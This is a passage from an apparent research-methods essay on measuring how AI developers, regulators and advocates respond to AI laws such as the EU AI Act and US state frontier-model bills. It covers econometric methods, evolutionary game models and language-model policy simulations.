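It helps to write down what rival theories predict before looking at the evidence. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) does this for the EU's AI Act. One theory, the Brussels effect, holds that EU rules become the global standard, partly because companies find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. The other, experimentalist governance, treats the Act as one of several approaches that governments learn from in a more open-ended way. Crum found the evidence closer to experimentalism, although much of the Act had yet to take effect.

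Comparing successive texts gives firmer evidence of what changed, especially if the researcher follows individual provisions instead of whole bills. For instance, Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists duties in SB 1047 that include an annual audit, which later became law in Illinois, and a ban on unreasonable risk, which did not. But a text can't show who asked for a change or why. The overlap between New York's and California's laws, for example, proves copying but not the motive for it.

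### Comparing companies that a rule covers with companies it does not

Difference-in-differences accounts for shared shocks by using a comparison group. Suppose a state makes large developers publish their safety tests and exempts small ones. The numbers below are invented.

| | Tests published per model, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Small developers | 2 | 5 | +3 |

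Large developers published five more tests, but small ones published three more without any legal duty. If large developers would also have added three, the law accounts for the other two:

Effect = (9 − 4) − (5 − 2) = 2

The calculation depends entirely on the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers usually check whether the groups were moving in parallel in earlier years, which makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it. If large developers had already added one test because they expected the law, their true starting point was 3 and the effect was 3, so the estimate is too low. It is also too low if small developers copied the large ones, because part of their increase was then due to the law.

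This method works poorly for frontier AI because the laws cover nearly all the companies that build the most capable models, and the exempt companies are different kinds of business. No published study seems to use the method to measure how a rule changed AI developers' conduct. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* uses it for a related question, whether share prices correct after the media or regulators first identify a company as exaggerating its use of AI, but this measures investors' response to the accusation rather than the company's.

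Sometimes a better comparison can be made within one company. For example, if Meta's housing ads are compared with its employment and credit ads, a shock that affected all of Meta could not explain the difference. Raji and Buolamwini's repeat audit of face analysis lacked the earlier measurements of Amazon and Kairos that the method requires.

### Share prices and lobbying reports

An event study measures how investors react to news. It subtracts the return a share would normally have earned that day from the return it did earn:

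Abnormal return = actual return − (usual sensitivity to the market × market return)

If the market rises 1 percent, a share that usually moves 1.2 times as much should rise 1.2 percent. If the share instead rises 3 percent on the day a government proposes a law, its abnormal return is 1.8 percentage points.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, applies the method to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal of the AI Act. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with prior compliance experience, and neither size nor lobbying explained it. Investors apparently expected the Act to give an advantage to firms that knew how to deal with EU rules.

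This is evidence about investors' expectations. Another finding is closer to evidence of conduct. Such companies earned a growing share of their revenue in the EU when their peers were less established there, though that might also reflect weaker competitors. Price changes also understate the effect of news that investors expected. If a law would reduce a company's value by 5 percent and investors already thought it 80 percent likely, its passage should move the price by only 1 percent.

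*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) follows news over time instead of around one announcement. It builds four measures of AI-risk news and tests whether shares more exposed to them earn different returns. For one measure, it calls the policy environment "a plausible economic channel", an appropriately cautious description. Share prices are of little use for studying OpenAI's most important decisions, since the company was not listed when it made them.

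Researchers could check lobbying reports to see whether a company's spending jumps when a bill advances. But federal totals are quarterly and aren't broken down by subject, so a jump in the quarter when the bill advanced could come from lobbying on something else, such as data centres.

### Experiments and interviews

In a survey experiment, researchers create a comparison group by randomly assigning participants to receive different information. Malhotra and colleagues used one to show that modest industry programmes weaken support for strict rules on packaging. To study AI oversight, researchers could tell a random half of participants that developers have published safety frameworks, then ask everyone whether audits should be compulsory. Because of the random assignment, a shared shock can't explain a difference between the groups.

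However, the people whose reactions matter most are few in number. A researcher needs about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a fall in support from 50 to 40 percent, but California has only 120 state legislators. Researchers would have to recruit staff from many states or settle for voters. Either way, they would learn only what people say they support, and a legislator who privately favours audits may still vote against them to avoid a super PAC's attention.

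Interviews can uncover private bargaining, and only they let a researcher ask people directly what they would otherwise have done. The answers need checking, because a lobbyist may exaggerate their influence to impress clients and an official may deny having given way. Wei and colleagues' interviews are a useful AI example, but they included no one from a developer, so they could show only what companies seemed to be doing, not what the companies had decided. Researchers studying adjustment should interview both sides of a negotiation separately, preferably before the outcome is known, because people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

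### Evolutionary games between users, developers and regulators

Some researchers instead use mathematical models from evolutionary game theory. They assume that people and organisations copy whatever has worked for others, and work out which habits survive. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations: users, who adopt or refuse an AI system; developers, who build it safely or unsafely; and regulators, who are strict or lenient.

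*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) reuses the model with specific payoffs. A developer gains 4 when users adopt its system, loses 0.5 if it makes the system safe, and loses 1.5 if a strict regulator catches it being unsafe. A regulator also gains 4 from adoption, for instance through taxes. It loses 0.5 if it is strict (more in a second scenario) and another 0.5 if it punishes a developer, but punishing also earns it a reward, r. The table gives the payoffs when users adopt.

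| Developer | Regulator | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Strict | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lenient | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Strict | 2.5 | 3 + r |
| Unsafe | Lenient | 4 | 4 |

Under strict regulation, developers do better by being safe, earning 3.5 rather than 2.5. But once developers are safe, a lenient regulator does better than a strict one, so leniency spreads. Unsafe developers then earn 4 while safe ones earn 3.5, so unsafe development spreads too. Rewards can bring strict regulators back if r is above 1, but only while there are unsafe developers to catch.

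Users can change this by adopting AI only where regulators have a reputation for being strict. A lenient regulator then earns nothing, while a strict one facing safe developers still earns 3.5. Safe development can persist if the regulator gains more from adoption than it spends on being strict, and if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. In the other scenario, where regulation costs 5, a strict regulator would lose 1 and safety would collapse.

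Strategies spread by imitation. One member of a population compares its payoff with another's and copies the other with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

where β measures how strongly success influences imitation. If the other earns 1 more, the probability is 73 percent when β is 1 and about 52 percent when β is 0.1. Now and then someone also switches at random, so an uncommon strategy always gets another chance.

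### Adding the media

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a population of commentators who inform users about regulators and developers. Commentators may pay to investigate or save the money and guess. Suppose a guess is wrong with probability w, a correct report gains a commentator b in reputation, and a wrong one loses c. Investigating is then the better choice when it costs less than w × (b + c). If w is one half and b and c are both 1, that limit is 1.

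When honest commentators investigate developers, safe development can persist even with lenient regulators, because users refuse unsafe products. When commentators investigate regulators instead, safe development persists only if regulators remain strict, and the same two conditions on costs and penalties apply. If unsafe AI harms its users, developers can also keep building unsafe AI that nobody adopts. The same rules can therefore lead to different outcomes, depending on where the parties start.

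*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI development without a regulator. Users can always adopt, never adopt, follow a free source that is right half the time, or pay for a reliable one. If every user follows the reliable source, a developer benefits from being safe when safety costs less than (2q − 1) × B, where q is the source's accuracy and B is the developer's gain from adoption. With the paper's values of q = 0.9 and B = 0.4, the limit is 0.32. In the full simulations, where some users ignored the source, cooperation broke down at a cost of about 0.25.

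Even when safe development survived, its level kept changing. Once most products were safe, users stopped paying for information and adopted everything. Unsafe developers then exploited them, which made reliable media worth paying for again. Of the 1,172,286 starting points tested, 38.6 percent ended in collapse, with every developer unsafe and no user adopting. In one example, starting with half the developers safe led to endless cycles, while starting with 45 percent led to collapse. In smaller simulated populations, random experimentation let developers and users escape the collapse.

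If cycles like these occur in reality, a one-year study could find safety improving or deteriorating depending on when it began. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) reports a related tipping point in a model where users choose between an audited AI and one that seeks approval. Above a critical level of adoption, the audited AI almost always takes over, and it then stays dominant even if the audit measures the wrong harms.

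These results are predictions, not observations of any company or regulator. Balabanova and colleagues used models partly because good data on the effects of AI regulation did not yet exist. The models' assumptions also fit frontier AI poorly. They assume large populations, often of 100 or more, whose members imitate past success, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of developers, who hire lawyers to predict what legislators will do next. *AI regulation*, an article on regulatory arbitrage, uses a game whose players have more foresight. A government decides whether to regulate, companies adapt or evade, and the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules across borders. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call for closer links between evolutionary models and experiments and field data, which would at least show whether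 the models' payoffs are realistic.

### Language models in the players' roles

Buscemi and colleagues also had language models play the game, with copies of GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both now outdated, as user, developer and regulator. In single-round games, letting users judge regulators by reputation made GPT-4o's players more trusting and cooperative, but it made Mistral Large's users refuse AI and its developers build it unsafely. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's players recovered after an early decline. Because changing the language model reversed the effect of the reputation policy, the result is probably about the language models.

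Balabanova and colleagues ran their four-player game with the same two models. As the theory predicted, the simulated commentators investigated when the reputational reward was large enough. The regulators were mostly lenient. In Hota and Jokinen's *NomicLaw* (2025), language models proposed and voted on rules for four AI dilemmas over five rounds, earning 10 points for a winning proposal. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that the game leaves out much of the political complexity of real lawmaking.

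Le and colleagues checked their simulation's output against records, which such studies usually don't do. They asked language models which groups would benefit and which would lose from each of 153 policies. A single prompt covering all the groups scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than separate role-played agents on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Letting the agents talk to one another did not consistently improve the results.

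The agents were also easily swayed by suggestions. In 121 cases where one agent had accepted another's proposal, the researchers replayed the decision with different messages. The agent took the proposed action in 5.8 percent of cases with no proposal, 35.5 percent after the full argument and 40.5 percent when the prompt merely named the action as an option, so the argument had no detectable effect beyond naming the action. In a simulation of American chip export controls, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese players until the instructions asked for partners from the opposing bloc, after which 37 of 72 did. A simulated company changing its position after hearing from a simulated regulator is therefore very weak evidence that real companies do the same. The replay still suggests that experiments on people should include a group that hears about a policy without any argument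 for it.

### A study of the state frontier bills

Researchers could use the state bills on frontier models to test whether the parties adjust to one another. If companies oppose a duty mainly because of its cost, their opposition should fall once another state has imposed it. To check this across organisations and provisions, researchers would record every provision in every dated version of the bills from California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, along with what each company and advocacy group said about it.

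| Provision | First state to enact it | Later bills in which to test positions |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | California, September 2025 | New York, Illinois, Massachusetts |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | New York, December 2025 | Illinois |
| Annual outside audit | Illinois, July 2026 | Massachusetts |
| Outside risk evaluation every 120 days | None | Comparison |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | None | Comparison |

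Two people would code each statement as support, opposition, neutrality or no stated position, without seeing its date. They will disagree sometimes. In an exercise by Le and colleagues, two people judged how 90 pairings of an organisation and a policy turned out, choosing between benefit, harm, neutral and uncertain. They agreed on 72 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.60:

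κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given these figures, the two coders would have agreed about 31 percent of the time by chance alone. When both chose either benefit or harm, they agreed 95 percent of the time, so most of the difficulty was in the unclear cases.

Many company positions will be hard to code. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic helped to shape amendments to SB 1047 that narrowed when a developer could be punished, then declined to explicitly support or oppose the final text. Coders should record the company's view of each clause separately from its view of the whole bill, and treat silence as missing information rather than consent. They should also code trade groups separately, because a company can stop publicly opposing a bill while a group it helps to fund continues to oppose it.

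The main test compares changes in opposition:

Opposition = usual view of the provision + general change that month + δ × enacted elsewhere

The first term is specific to each organisation and provision. The second absorbs shocks such as the Hugging Face hack, as long as they affect views of all provisions equally. "Enacted elsewhere" is 1 once another state has adopted the provision and 0 before. If earlier enactment reduces opposition, δ should be negative, and more negative for companies that the earlier law binds than for investors or small startups, which save nothing when a second state copies it.

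With only three enactments, a fair way to judge the result is to reassign the enactment dates among the provisions in every possible way and count how often a fall at least as large appears. The five provisions in the table allow 60 arrangements, so the fall under the real dates would have to be among the three largest to meet the usual 5 percent standard. Ten provisions would allow 720, but splitting one duty into several adds little evidence if companies always take the same view of all its parts.

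Companies may adjust to a law before it is enacted, so the researchers should repeat the test using the date each bill first passed a chamber, and examine the months before that date. They also need to consider that legislators may enact a provision because companies have stopped opposing it. Enactments that surprised the companies, if there are any, would be the most informative.

Several results would count against mutual adjustment.

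| Result | More likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Opposition falls equally for provisions that no state has enacted | A shared shock or a general change of mood |
| Opposition falls equally among organisations that the earlier law does not bind | Something other than the cost of compliance |
| Opposition falls before the provision had a realistic chance anywhere | Companies changed first, which made enactment easier |
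| Companies change, but legislators and advocates do not respond | One-sided adaptation |

If opposition didn't fall at all, that would count against the explanation based on compliance costs, although companies might still be adjusting in other ways. Researchers would test the other direction by checking whether legislators are more likely to include a provision after a large developer accepts it, and whether advocates then ask for something stricter. The evidence so far is mixed, since New York's sponsors treated SB 53 as a minimum but the Massachusetts Senate kept California's reporting deadline.

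### The records that disclosure law would have to supply

Bills, testimony and public letters are enough to begin this study, but they would not show positions that companies take only in private. A company could praise audits in public while its lobbyists ask a governor's office to remove an audit requirement from a bill. To detect that, researchers would need lobbying reports that list the bill, the provision, the position and the date. They would also need the draft wording that outside organisations send to legislators and governors, including during New York's negotiations over chapter amendments.

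Trade groups would have to disclose which members paid for a campaign, because otherwise a company can oppose a provision without being named. The same duties should apply to advocacy groups and their funders, since the test concerns their conduct too. Publishing drafts immediately might make negotiators less frank or push them towards phone calls. Releasing the drafts a few months after a bill passes or dies would reduce that problem, and researchers studying past decisions can wait that long.
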